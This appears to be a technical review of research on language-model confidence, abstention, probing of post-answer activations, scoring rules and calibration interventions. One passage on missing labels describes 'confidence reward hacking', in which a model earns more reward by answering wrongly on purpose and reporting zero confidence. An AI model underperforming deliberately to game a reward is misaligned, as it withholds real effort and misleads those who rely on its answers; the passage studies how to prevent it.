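To examine the state, Kumaran gave Gemma 4 the 2,000 SimpleQA questions with its earlier answers and recorded its activations at the first token after each answer. As in the earlier experiments on verbal confidence, this was the state that forms when the model reads its answer back. The prompt ended at that token, before any request for confidence or mention of abstention.

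Kumaran trained one linear probe to predict whether the answer was right and another to predict whether the model would withhold it in the second phase. The correctness probe reached an AUROC of about 0.66 by layer 30 and improved little after that. The decision probe reached 0.94 at layer 38. Verbal and log-probability confidence together predicted the decision with an AUROC about 0.12 lower at best, so the state held information about the later decision that neither measure fully captured. Gemma 3 gave similar results, with 0.95 for the decision and 0.64 for correctness.

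The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 partly reflects what the probes had to predict, since a model's own decision should be easier to read from its activations than a fact about the world. Gemma always gave its most probable output, and the abstention prompt only added a fixed instruction to the question and answer, so the question and answer determined the decision. Correctness depends on facts the model may never have learned, and no probe can recover those from its activations. Gemma 4's log-probability confidence, the best of the three confidence signals, also had an AUROC of 0.66 on these questions, so the post-answer state contained about as much information about correctness as that signal did.

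MMLU-Pro would be a stronger test than SimpleQA, the only dataset for which Kumaran reports the Gemma 4 probes. Gemma 4's log-probability confidence reached an AUROC of 0.80 on MMLU-Pro, so there is more information about correctness that the post-answer state could contain. If a correctness probe on that state still reached only 0.66, that would show that the state omits information the model used to choose its answer.

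Gemma 4's poor selectivity on SimpleQA also makes a large difference unavoidable. The model withheld right answers almost as often as wrong ones, so its decision whether to withhold an answer predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.514. Any direction in the state that predicts this decision well must therefore predict correctness poorly. The result reflects a real weakness in the model, but it could occur without a special kind of confidence state.

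Kumaran's best reply to the general worry is the comparison with log-probabilities. When log-probabilities were used to predict the same two outcomes, a decision by the model and a fact about the world, they showed almost no gap on average. If the gap came only from one outcome being easier to predict, they should have shown it too. This is evidence against a purely generic explanation, but it doesn't rule out that the model bases its decisions on an internal estimate close to its verbal report, which would be enough to produce a gap in the report.

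A second reply uses a control position, the last token of the question, where the decision probe reached 0.68 and the correctness probe 0.53. Kumaran infers that most of the decision signal emerges after the model has committed to an answer. But the control position also comes before the answer options, so some of the rise from 0.68 to 0.94 could come from reading them, for instance if two look equally plausible. A probe at the end of the option list would separate the two explanations.

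At layer 38, the weights of the two Gemma 4 probes were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of −0.01. This adds little to the AUROC values, because two directions in a space this large usually have a similarity near zero and the two labels were almost unrelated in Gemma 4. It does show that the probes had not found the same signal. Miao and Ungar, whose work Tran summarises, likewise found that a probe for accuracy was nearly orthogonal to the direction behind stated confidence.

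When Kumaran projected the states onto the decision direction, they formed two clusters 3.06 standard deviations apart. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the trials, close to the 15.3% of answers the model withheld. Kumaran interprets this as a nearly categorical commit-or-abstain signal, present before the model is given the option to abstain. Overfitting may account for some of the separation. Kumaran held trials out when scoring the probes, but the method for this analysis projects all 2,000 trials onto a single set of weights. With more dimensions than trials, as in Gemma 3, a probe can separate its training examples under almost any labels. The states separated only weakly along the correctness direction, which suggests that overfitting is not the whole explanation. Projecting only held-out trials would show how much of the separation remains without it.

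The work is also a single-author preprint, and some of its figures conflict. According to the main text, the decision accounted for more of the variation in verbal confidence than correctness did in 14 of 16 reasoning-model combinations, but the full table supports 13. For Gemma 3, the paper reports that all the confidence measures combined predict the decision with a score of 0.65 at best, but elsewhere it gives 0.79 for phrase ratings alone. The post-answer state's advantage over these measures is therefore probably closer to 0.15 than the reported 0.30. These conflicts don't affect the main pattern, but no independent group appears to have repeated the activation experiments.

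### What the steering experiment changed

Kumaran then tested whether a direction taken from the post-answer state could change Gemma 4's decisions. One steering vector was the difference between the average states for high and low verbal confidence, using 100 trials of each. A second used high and low log-probability confidence. The two overlapped, with cosine similarities of 0.35 to 0.48 in layers 31 to 40, so Kumaran subtracted from each vector the part that pointed along the other. The remaining part of the verbal vector v, with ℓ as the log-probability vector scaled to length 1, is

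v′ = v − (v · ℓ) ℓ

In 200 separate trials, steering along v′ towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect in the other direction, possibly because the model already rarely abstained. The corresponding part of the log-probability vector also changed abstention, so the decision was sensitive to both signals. In Gemma 3, the two original vectors were too similar (a similarity of about 0.80) for Kumaran to separate their effects.

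The vectors came from the post-answer position, but Kumaran added them at the last token of the abstention prompt, where the model chooses whether to show or withhold the answer, and did not edit the stored state itself. The experiment shows that the decision responds to a direction also present in that state. It does not show whether the model retrieves the stored information when it decides, because the model could instead evaluate the answer again and represent the result along the same direction.

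Kumaran justifies the choice of position by noting that steering has to happen no later than the point where the model produces its decision, which still allows earlier positions. In their study of verbal confidence, Kumaran and colleagues had already changed and swapped the state at the position right after the answer. The same swap inside the abstention prompt would directly test whether the decision depends on that stored state. It would if a state from a withheld answer made the model withhold an answer it would otherwise show. The closest existing evidence concerns error detection, where restoring the post-answer state recovered most of what corrupting the answer had removed. This dependence remains untested for abstention, and the training proposal needs it, because if the model evaluates its answer again when it decides, better information in the stored state might never affect the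 decision.

### When the user replies

All of these experiments stop after one answer. In October 2026, Tran trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answers were right, then froze it and applied it to the model's answer after the user's next message. In that message, the user asked again, agreed, supplied the right answer or pressed a plausible wrong one, depending on the condition.

In Qwen2.5-7B, 81 of 200 TriviaQA answers were wrong and stayed wrong when the user asked again. If the probe tracked correctness, its score should have stayed level on these answers, but it rose by an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also rose by 0.64 when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it. In a follow-up analysis, it fell by 0.35 when the user talked the model out of a right answer. Tran therefore describes the score as following the answer the model keeps.

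A probe can score well on questions it was trained on, so Tran repeated the analysis on questions left out of the probe's training. The rise on persistent errors was still 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B and was 0.20 in Llama-3-8B, but it disappeared or became unreliable in the other four models. The original analysis had found a rise in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, so most of that consistency came from testing the probe on its own training questions. Tran also fitted probes to randomly shuffled labels. Their scores stayed near zero in Qwen2.5-7B, which is evidence against the idea that any probe's score would rise in a second turn.

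This supports Kumaran's claim only indirectly. Tran's probe read activations from the answer itself rather than from the post-answer state, and keeping an answer when asked again is different from choosing to show it to a user. Tran did no steering. The result was also exploratory, and neither of the two hypotheses Tran had registered for the pilot held up.

A confidence state trained to track correctness on first answers may stop doing so once the user replies. When the user argued for a wrong answer, the AUROC of Tran's probe for correctness fell from 0.85 to 0.65 on held-out questions. Giving Qwen2.5-7B the option to abstain did not solve the problem, because it withheld 62% of the answers that had stayed right as well as 94% of its persistent errors.

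### Whether post-training causes the split

Kumaran conjectures that current post-training, the stages that turn a text-predicting model into an assistant, rewards confidence-like signals without tying them to the truth. Testing this would require measuring the decision–truth gap before and after post-training, but Kumaran measured it only in finished models.

Other work does show that post-training affects confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several studies in which models' token probabilities were well calibrated before post-training and much less so afterwards. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed the open Tülu 3 models from their Llama base through three stages: imitating example responses, training on preferences between pairs of responses, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. These models and a similar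 series of Mistral models produced up to 13.7 times as many confident errors after the later stages.

That increase is not yet evidence for the conjecture. If training raises a model's confidence in all its answers, it will produce more confident errors even if the model still ranks right answers above wrong ones as well as before. The measures in that comparison also came from token probabilities, the kind of confidence that Kumaran found more closely tied to correctness. To support the conjecture, training would have to weaken the link between correctness and either verbal confidence or the post-answer state.

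Li, Du and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*. They trained three versions of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers. In on-policy distillation, the model wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's probabilities at each token.

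Li and colleagues measured confidence from how strongly the model's probabilities favoured a few possible next tokens. Before the model began reasoning, they tested whether this confidence predicted success on the problem. Afterwards, they sampled many solutions per problem and compared a vote among all of them with one among the most confident tenth. If confidence tracks correctness across solutions, the second vote should be more accurate.

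| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, most confident tenth votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Reinforcement learning produced the worst confidence signal before reasoning and the best one after it. The early signal scored 0.320, worse than guessing, because the model tended to be more confident on problems it would fail. Once the model had settled on a line of reasoning, its confidence clearly separated right solutions from wrong ones. With distillation, early confidence was useful, but the model later became more confident in wrong solutions than in right ones. These results are averages over four tests, and more than half of reinforcement learning's gain from selecting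 confident solutions came from one of them, AIME 2025, a small set of competition problems.

The results suggest that post-training can change where a model's confidence is informative without making it better or worse everywhere. They are also evidence against the broader conjecture that reinforcement learning generally stops confidence from tracking correctness. But Kumaran's conjecture concerns training that rewards caution and style, whereas Li and colleagues based the reward only on whether the answer was right. They also started from an instruction-tuned model and did not measure verbal confidence, abstention or the post-answer state.

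*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) points to a different ranking of methods. It compared supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and preference training on Qwen3-4B, using the same data for each. Confidence had an average AUROC of 0.879 and an ECE of 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 0.809 and 0.135 after reinforcement learning. The data included exercises in evaluating answers, which gave the supervised version direct practice at recognising correct ones. This may explain why it did better here than in the mathematics study. Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning, so the result also suggests that later training can repair some of the damage to confidence. The comparison did not establish whether the repair extends to the state the model uses to report its confidence.

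The Tülu 3 series would allow a more direct test because its checkpoints from every stage are public. Researchers could run Kumaran's two phases on each checkpoint and train the same two probes on its post-answer state. If the gap widened after preference training while the log-probability gap stayed near zero, that would support the conjecture. The base model may not respond reliably when asked for its confidence or a decision, because it has had no instruction tuning. Researchers could include worked examples in its prompt, but they would need to give the later checkpoints the same examples to keep the comparison fair.

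## What anchoring to correctness means and when it conflicts with abstention

Kumaran asks whether training can anchor the post-answer state more tightly to correctness. That could mean making correctness easier to decode from the state, making it account for more of the state's variation, or making the model's confidence reports and abstention decisions depend on it.

### Three meanings of anchoring

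Decodability is the easiest to measure, using the AUROC of a correctness probe on new questions. If training raised Gemma 4's AUROC on SimpleQA from 0.66 to 0.80, correctness would be easier to decode, whether or not the model used the extra information.

To measure variation, Kumaran used a statistic called partial η²:

partial η² = V(factor) / (V(factor) + V(unexplained))

V(factor) is the variation that a factor such as correctness accounts for, and V(unexplained) is what remains after accounting for correctness, the abstention decision and their interaction. In Gemma 4, correctness had a partial η² of about 0.06 in the correctness probe's output, while the decision had one of 0.49 in the decision probe's output. Kumaran concludes that the decision organises the state far more than correctness does. But these figures describe only the outputs of two probes, and the state has thousands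 of dimensions. They also add little to the AUROC values, because if the correctness probe's scores for right and wrong answers followed two normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.66 would already imply a partial η² of about 0.08.

Training could also increase the share of the state's variance linked to correctness without adding any information about correctness. Suppose 1% of the variance lies along the direction that best separates right answers from wrong ones. Stretching the state tenfold along that direction raises the share to about 50%, but a probe reading that direction would still rank the answers in the same order. The stretch might help if the signal had been too weak for later layers to use, but we could only tell by testing the model's behaviour.

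Anchoring requires that correctness can be decoded from the model's confidence state, but users benefit only if the model's reports and decisions also depend on that information. To test this, researchers have to change the correctness information in the state, leave everything else alone, and check whether the report and the decision change as they should.

Suppose training produced a state with two separate components, one that tracks correctness and one that tracks how familiar the name in the answer is. When the model answers the award question with Kazuo Tanaka, the correctness component is low and the familiarity component is high. A probe correctly flags the answer as an error. But if the model's report and decision depend only on familiarity, it still replies "Almost certain" and shows the wrong name.

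The algebra is simple if the decision depends on a weighted sum w · h of the numbers in the state h. Training that moves a wrong answer's state a distance δ against the correctness direction v changes this sum to

w · (h − δv) = w · h − δ (w · v)

When w and v are at right angles, the last term is zero, so the decision stays the same however far training moves the state. Kumaran's two probe directions were almost at right angles in Gemma 4. That doesn't prove the problem would occur there, because the model may not use the decision probe's direction, and later layers can combine directions in more complicated ways.

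### How right-or-wrong labels can teach probabilities

To decide whether to abstain, a model needs the probability that its answer is right, but a training label records only whether the answer was right. Proper scoring rules let a model learn the probability from such labels. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain these rules with a forecasting tournament. A forecaster states a probability, the event happens or doesn't, and a rule sets the penalty. The rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a higher expected penalty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use the same definition with rewards instead of penalties. The study of scoring rules began in weather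 forecasting, where in 1950 Brier looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

Squared error, the basis of the Brier score, is strictly proper because its expected value is lowest only when the stated confidence c equals the true probability p. For an answer with a 40% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.24 for stating 40%, 0.40 for stating 0%, and 0.49 for stating 90%. Absolute error, |c − z|, where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, is not proper. For the same answer, its expected value is 0.48 at 40% confidence and 0.40 at 0%, so it pushes the model towards false certainty.

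Nobody knows p during training, but the labels supply it on average. Suppose a model gives 300 answers that it cannot tell apart, and 120 are right. A single confidence value c for all of them produces a total squared error of

120(1 − c)² + 180c²

This is lowest at c = 0.4, the share of right answers, even though no individual label is 0.4.

The logarithmic score, the standard loss for training probes on yes-or-no labels, is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident errors much more than squared error does. A wrong answer has a penalty of 4.6 at 99% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%, while squared error never exceeds 1. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Perfect probabilities would score best under either rule, but a language model's confidence will be imperfect, so the choice of loss affects which errors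 training removes.

### The best rule for abstaining

The best rule for abstaining comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the best average result. For a language model, suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points, and abstaining earns 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

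p − k(1 − p)

This is positive when

p > k / (1 + k)

The model should answer when its confidence is above a threshold and abstain when it is below, a policy known as Chow's rule. The threshold is 75% when the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, and 20% when the penalty is 0.25.

Different scoring schemes can require the same decisions. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets the cost of an error at 1, of abstaining at r and of a right answer at 0, so the threshold is 1 − r. When r is 0.25, the threshold is 75%, the same as with a penalty of 3 for an error. One prompt in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) offers 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, so the threshold is again 75%.

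*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes test instructions that tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t and set the penalty for a mistake at t/(1 − t). The penalty has to match the stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* uses a penalty of 3 for a threshold of 75%, correcting a 2025 preprint that gives 2. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%, so a model that was 70% sure would score better on average by answering, even though the instructions tell it to abstain.

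### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and its answers fall into three groups with different chances of being right.

| Answers | Chance of being right | Right | Wrong | Points if shown, k = 3 | Points if shown, k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.90 | 450 | 50 | +300 | +437.5 |
| 300 | 0.40 | 120 | 180 | −420 | +75 |
| 200 | 0.15 | 30 | 170 | −480 | −12.5 |

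When k is 3, the model should show only the answers with a 90% chance of being right, which scores 300. Showing everything would score −600, while always abstaining would score 0. When k is 0.25, the model should also show the answers with a 40% chance, and the best score is 512.5.

Suppose the model has only a fixed commit signal, which is on for the 500 safest answers and off for the rest. When k is 3, the model scores 300, the same as if it knew every probability. This is because Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains. If the threshold is 80%, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

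The commit signal does worse when the penalty changes. If k falls to 0.25 and the signal still admits only the 500 safest answers, the model scores 437.5, which is 75 points below the best possible score of 512.5. Showing all 1,000 answers would raise the score to 500, but the model cannot reach 512.5 because the signal cannot separate answers with a 40% chance of being correct from those with a 15% chance.

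A commit signal can therefore be useful without being a graded estimate of correctness. Gemma 4's signal on SimpleQA was too unselective to be useful in this way.

### Why a perfect signal still has a gap

Suppose the model in the example reports the true probabilities and follows Chow's rule with k = 3. Its confidence perfectly separates the answers it shows from those it withholds, so the AUROC for abstention is 1. Correctness is harder to predict, because 50 of the answers with 90% confidence are wrong and 150 of those with lower confidence are right. The 600 right and 400 wrong answers form 240,000 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 177,900 of them, and 49,200 are ties, so

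AUROC(correctness) = (177,900 + 49,200 / 2) / 240,000 ≈ 0.84

The decision–truth gap is about 0.16 even though the confidence is perfectly calibrated and the decisions are the best possible, so a gap of this size is not evidence of a fault by itself. Kumaran measured the same median gap for phrase ratings in reasoning models, but the match doesn't show that those models were behaving ideally.

A gap of zero would also be a bad training target. If the decision follows a threshold on confidence, the gap is 1 minus the AUROC for correctness, so it closes only when confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Where that is impossible, training can still close the gap by making the decisions worse. Kumaran notes that the gap shrinks under a softer decision rule, where the model sometimes shows low-confidence answers and withholds high-confidence ones. In the example, suppose the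 model withholds a random 78 of its 500 safest answers and shows a random 78 of the others instead. This lowers the AUROC for abstention to 0.84 and closes the gap, but it also lowers the score from 300 to about 113.

The AUROC for correctness and the score under a stated penalty are more informative. On SimpleQA, the evidence of a problem with Gemma 4's phrase ratings was that they barely predicted correctness, not the size of the gap.

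### Why the goals agree in the ideal case

If the confidence state gives the true probability that the answer is correct, given all the information available to the model, and the model abstains whenever that probability is below the right threshold, no other policy using the same information has a higher expected score. In that case, anchoring the state to correctness helps abstention at every penalty.

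The mathematics of confidence rewards leads to the same conclusion. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a rescaled version of the scoring rule, in which τ is the threshold. A right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and abstaining earns 0. Suppose a model states its confidence c once, and an automatic rule shows the answer for every threshold below c. Adding up the scores over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling the total gives

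right answer: 2 ∫₀ᶜ (1 − τ) dτ = 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −2 ∫₀ᶜ τ dτ = −c²

RLCR, which scores both the answer and the stated confidence, uses exactly these rewards, so in effect it trains a model for every abstention threshold at once. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, that any non-negative, continuous weighting of the thresholds produces a proper reward, provided the total reward stays finite. A developer who expects mostly high-stakes use could therefore give more weight to high thresholds and still reward honest confidence.

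Real training can fall short of this ideal in several ways, and the goals may then conflict.

### Missing knowledge and the pull towards the average

Waghmare and Ziegel present a theorem that, under a proper rule, the best forecast from limited information is the probability given that information. If the state in the example contained nothing to distinguish the three groups, the best confidence would be 60% for every answer. With k = 3, the model would then abstain on everything and score 0 instead of 300.

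A confidence state that only partly tracks correctness can be just as unhelpful. If the state identifies the 200 answers with a 15% chance of being correct but cannot separate the other two groups, the best confidence for the remaining 800 answers is about 71%, still below the 75% threshold. The average squared error falls from 0.24 to 0.19, so training appears to be working, but the model still abstains on everything.

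This reduces the score only if the model previously had a better basis for its decisions. If the post-answer state already contained a useful commit signal, a good estimate of correctness would use it. The risk arises when the model had been re-evaluating the answer at decision time, using information the state lacked, and training leads it to rely on the state instead.

Calibrating a model's confidence could pull it strongly towards the model's average accuracy. Gemma 4, for example, was right 58% of the time on SimpleQA. If its correctness probe's scores for right and wrong answers followed two normal curves of equal width, a calibrated confidence based on those scores would exceed 75% for only about 11% of answers.

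Terven and colleagues saw a similar effect in Qwen3-14B. They asked the model whether each of its answers was true, converted its response into a calibrated probability, and showed only answers above a threshold. On 2,000 TriviaQA questions, only two answers passed a threshold of 85%. They also trained a separate copy of the model to judge the answers, which raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85. With this copy's judgements, 21% of answers passed the same threshold, and 89% of those were right. They calibrated both sets of probabilities the same way, so the extra coverage came from a more informative signal.

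The average that confidence moves towards comes from the training data. Terven and colleagues calibrated their scores on TriviaQA and applied them unchanged to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, where the model did worse. The trained judge still ranked answers better than the original judgements did, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.65. But only 54% of the answers it rated above 65% were graded as correct, and its average score over the two thresholds was slightly lower than the score for always abstaining. Part of the shortfall arose because automatic grading marked some valid answers as wrong.

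Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. A language model might similarly need different thresholds for different subjects if training left it overconfident in some and underconfident in others.

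### How training could disrupt the decision

Training on correctness labels might also unintentionally shift the state along the direction the model uses to decide whether to abstain. In the Gemma 4 results, the states formed two clusters about 3 standard deviations apart along this direction. As a rough illustration, suppose the model's cut-off lies halfway between the clusters and training moves every state 1.5 standard deviations towards the commit cluster. The model would then show about half of the answers it used to withhold, but a correctness probe at right angles to that movement would give the same scores as before.

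Such a change would do harm if the direction represents good reasons for caution that a correctness label leaves out, rather than just a mistaken estimate of correctness.

An obvious safeguard is to penalise changes to the decision. With s for the correctness estimate read from the state and d for the model's tendency to show the answer, the loss would be

(s − z)² + λ (d after training − d before training)²

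With a large λ, the safeguard keeps the model's decisions from changing, so better information about correctness cannot improve them. A small λ allows improvement but protects less of what already worked. Training therefore needs to preserve how well the model abstains under a stated penalty, rather than each of its old decisions.

### Stakes and instructions

How harmful an error would be should affect whether a model gives or withholds its answer, but it doesn't change the probability that the answer is right. In Kumaran's experiment, GPT-4o withheld about twice as many of its SimpleQA answers when the prompt urged caution. That instruction came after the answer, so it could not have affected the post-answer state and must have acted later in the computation.

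The order of instructions and answer matters, because instructions given first can affect the state. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models with prompts that stated the scoring rule before the answer. One version set no penalty for errors, and another subtracted 100 points for a wrong answer. By Chow's rule, the threshold is 0 in the first version and about 99% in the second. If a model gives the same answer with the same chance of being right under both, a state anchored to correctness should also be the same, while a state that represents readiness to commit should be very different.

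Training on correctness labels would therefore tend to make the state independent of the penalty. That would be harmless if the model could still read the penalty from the prompt and combine it with the probability when it decides. But if the model had been using the post-answer state to carry the penalty forward, its decisions might become less sensitive to the penalty even as its estimates of correctness improved.

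Some reasons for abstaining don't depend on how likely the answer is to be correct. Terven and colleagues mention questions that lack necessary information or rest on a false premise. A model might guess what an incomplete question meant and happen to match the reference answer. The correctness label would then reward high confidence when the model should have asked for more information or abstained.

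### Missing labels for withheld answers

When a model answers or abstains in a single step, researchers have correctness labels only for the questions it answers, because "I don't know" gives them nothing to grade. Terven and colleagues asked for a best short answer to every question, but they could still assess confidence on only 1,784 of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and 349 of 500 from NQ-Open, because the remaining responses were invalid or abstentions. In Kumaran's experiment, the model has to choose an answer before it decides whether to show it, so researchers can grade the withheld answers too.

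The missing labels matter most when the model already abstains well. Suppose the model in the example shows only its 500 safest answers and is trained only on their labels. A confidence of 90% for every answer fits those labels as well as possible. The training data leave out the other 500 answers, which are right only 30% of the time. If the model applied the same confidence to them and followed Chow's rule with k = 3, it would show all 1,000 answers and its score would fall from 300 to −600.

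Treating every abstention as a wrong answer can reward the model for failing on purpose, a problem Tan and colleagues call confidence reward hacking. Under a reward based only on squared error, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right earns −0.24 on average. A deliberately wrong answer, or an abstention that counts as wrong, earns 0 if the model reports zero confidence in it. The model's confidence would then match correctness perfectly, but the model would no longer be trying to answer correctly. Tan and colleagues report that this can happen selectively on practical datasets.

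A safer approach is to require a draft answer to every training question, grade all the drafts, and reward the model for being right as well as for honest confidence. RLCR does this by adding 1 point for a right answer, so the honest attempt earns 0.36 on average, more than the deliberate failure. Tan and colleagues prove that the reward is safe only if the squared-error term has no more weight than the point for being right. If it had twice the weight, an honest attempt with a 40% chance of success would earn −0.08 on average, and failing on purpose would again earn more.

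## Methods that change the reported confidence

Kumaran's proposal assumes that the post-answer state needs more training on correctness. An alternative explanation is that the model already represents how likely it is to be right, but the readout that turns internal states into a confidence rating is faulty. If so, repairing the readout would be enough, and it would avoid the risk of damaging other information in the state.

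### Accuracy and stated confidence as separate directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue for the readout diagnosis. They studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three prompts. The first asked the model to solve a problem and did not mention confidence. The second asked how confident the model was that it could solve the problem, and told it not to try. The third asked for both a solution and the model's confidence. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything.

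They then had the model answer each question 50 times and took the share of correct answers as its true accuracy on that question. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe on activations from the solving prompt explained up to 55% of the variance in that accuracy. A second probe, on activations from the confidence prompt, explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

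As with Kumaran's probes, a value near zero means little by itself, so Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with 79 for random sets. Removing the ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with at least 96% of its explained variance, but removing the confidence directions reduced the accuracy probe's explained variance by up to 28% in some layers. The two signals are mostly separate, with some overlap.

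These probes read a different state from Kumaran's, at the end of the prompt, before the model has an answer. The accuracy probe therefore estimates how often the model gets the question right, not whether a particular answer is right. In the award example, its estimate would be the same whether the model went on to pick Michael Sugeno or Kazuo Tanaka.

Miao and Ungar also report that asking for a solution and a rating together makes matters worse. They subtracted average activations to get one direction from low to high confidence and another from low to high accuracy. The similarity between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 with the joint prompt. They call this reasoning contamination and suggest that the model treats the effort of a hard problem as a sign that it is doing well. But the joint prompt in their appendix asks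 for the rating before the solution, and the activations were taken before the model wrote either, so no written reasoning could have contaminated its confidence. The joint request does change the model's internal state, but the reason is still unknown.

### Steering the report towards the probe

Miao and Ungar used a confidence direction in the model's activations to change its reported confidence. To find this direction, they asked the model to rate its confidence on each problem under 11 framings, ranging from an instruction to assume that it was probably wrong to no instruction at all. For each problem, they subtracted the average activation for ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%, then averaged these differences over problems. Comparing ratings of the same problem removes the effect of difficulty, but the direction may partly represent an instruction to sound cautious.

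Adding the direction raised Mistral's average confidence on mathematics problems from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%. Qwen's confidence on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, moved only between 53% and 64%. Directions from base models also worked in their instruction-tuned versions, so post-training had not erased them.

The correction then works in three steps:

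1. The accuracy probe estimates the model's chance of solving the problem, and a curve fitted on separate problems rescales the estimate.
2. The researchers measure the average confidence the model states at each steering strength, and use this to look up the strength that produces the probe's estimate. If the probe gives 30% and the model would normally state 65%, they steer downwards until the expected report is 30%.
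3. The model rates the problem 50 times under that steering, and the average becomes its reported confidence.

On the MATH test, ECE fell from 14.9% to 3.7% in Llama, from 35.1% to 3.3% in Mistral and from 36.0% to 10.7% in Qwen. The paper describes this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but its figures give factors between 3.4 and 10.6.

The procedure makes the model repeat the probe's estimate, so the gains mostly measure the quality of the probe. A developer could get the same benefit by showing users the probe's number. The experiment does show that the reported confidence can change a lot while the answers stay the same, because the model solves the problem in a separate, unsteered run. The procedure changes neither the model's weights nor its state after the answer.

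### Components that inflate confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the model that produce inflated ratings. They used small Qwen and Llama models, which answered a factual question and then rated the answer from 0 to 99. They measured confidence as the model's average raw score for six high ratings, from 70 to 99, minus its average raw score for six low ratings, from 0 to 30.

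For each wrong answer, they replaced the model's answer with the correct one and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They kept the cases in which this sharply lowered confidence, meaning that the model was more confident in its wrong answer than in the correct one. They then scored every connection between the model's components. A connection scored highly if its output differed between the two prompts and the confidence measure was sensitive to that difference.

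The 3,000 highest-scoring connections in the network, fewer than 0.6% of the total, reproduced roughly 70% or more of the effect on their own. Removing them eliminated 74–79% of the preference for high ratings on two sets of factual questions, PopQA and NQ-Open. The most important components were in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across question sets.

Zhao and colleagues ran a control experiment on Qwen and PopQA to examine what these components respond to. They replaced the model's wrong answers with the correct answer, another wrong answer of the right type, or something unrelated. For example, when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model answered "architect", and the replacements were "politician" (the correct answer), "priest" and "board game".

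| Replacement for the model's wrong answer | Average change in the confidence measure |
|---|---|
| True answer | −8.50 |
| Another wording of the true answer | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | −7.71 |
| Unrelated answer of similar length | −8.68 |

Confidence fell by about the same amount each time. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the components follow the answer the model has committed to, whether or not it is true. This is close to Kumaran's claim about commit-readiness, but the evidence here comes from the readout and from selected cases. In the cases they set aside, the true answer raised confidence, and a search found different components, with none of the top ten in common. The model may therefore have a second route that does respond to truth.

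Shifting the outputs of the top ten components against the overconfident direction reduced Qwen's ECE on PopQA from 0.492 to 0.111 and Llama's from 0.570 to 0.020. The gains were smaller on MMLU, where Qwen's ECE fell from 0.281 to 0.188. The paper reports no AUROC, but the strongest calibration gains seem to have reduced discrimination somewhat. Increasing the steering strength in Llama from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. When the Brier score worsens while calibration improves, the ratings have become less informative.

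Much simpler methods calibrate the reported confidence at least as well as the intervention. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy, gave a lower ECE in all four of the paper's comparisons, though it cannot improve the ranking of answers. The intervention is useful instead as evidence of where the inflation arises. It acts at the last token before the rating, so it cannot affect the earlier post-answer state.

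### Lowering confidence only in likely errors

Lowering all confidence ratings also lowers the justified ones. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this with probe-conditioned head intervention. In the study, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B solved mathematics problems in a fixed format, giving their reasoning, their answer, and a "yes" or "no" for whether they were confident. Six fixed tokens separate the answer from the "yes" or "no".

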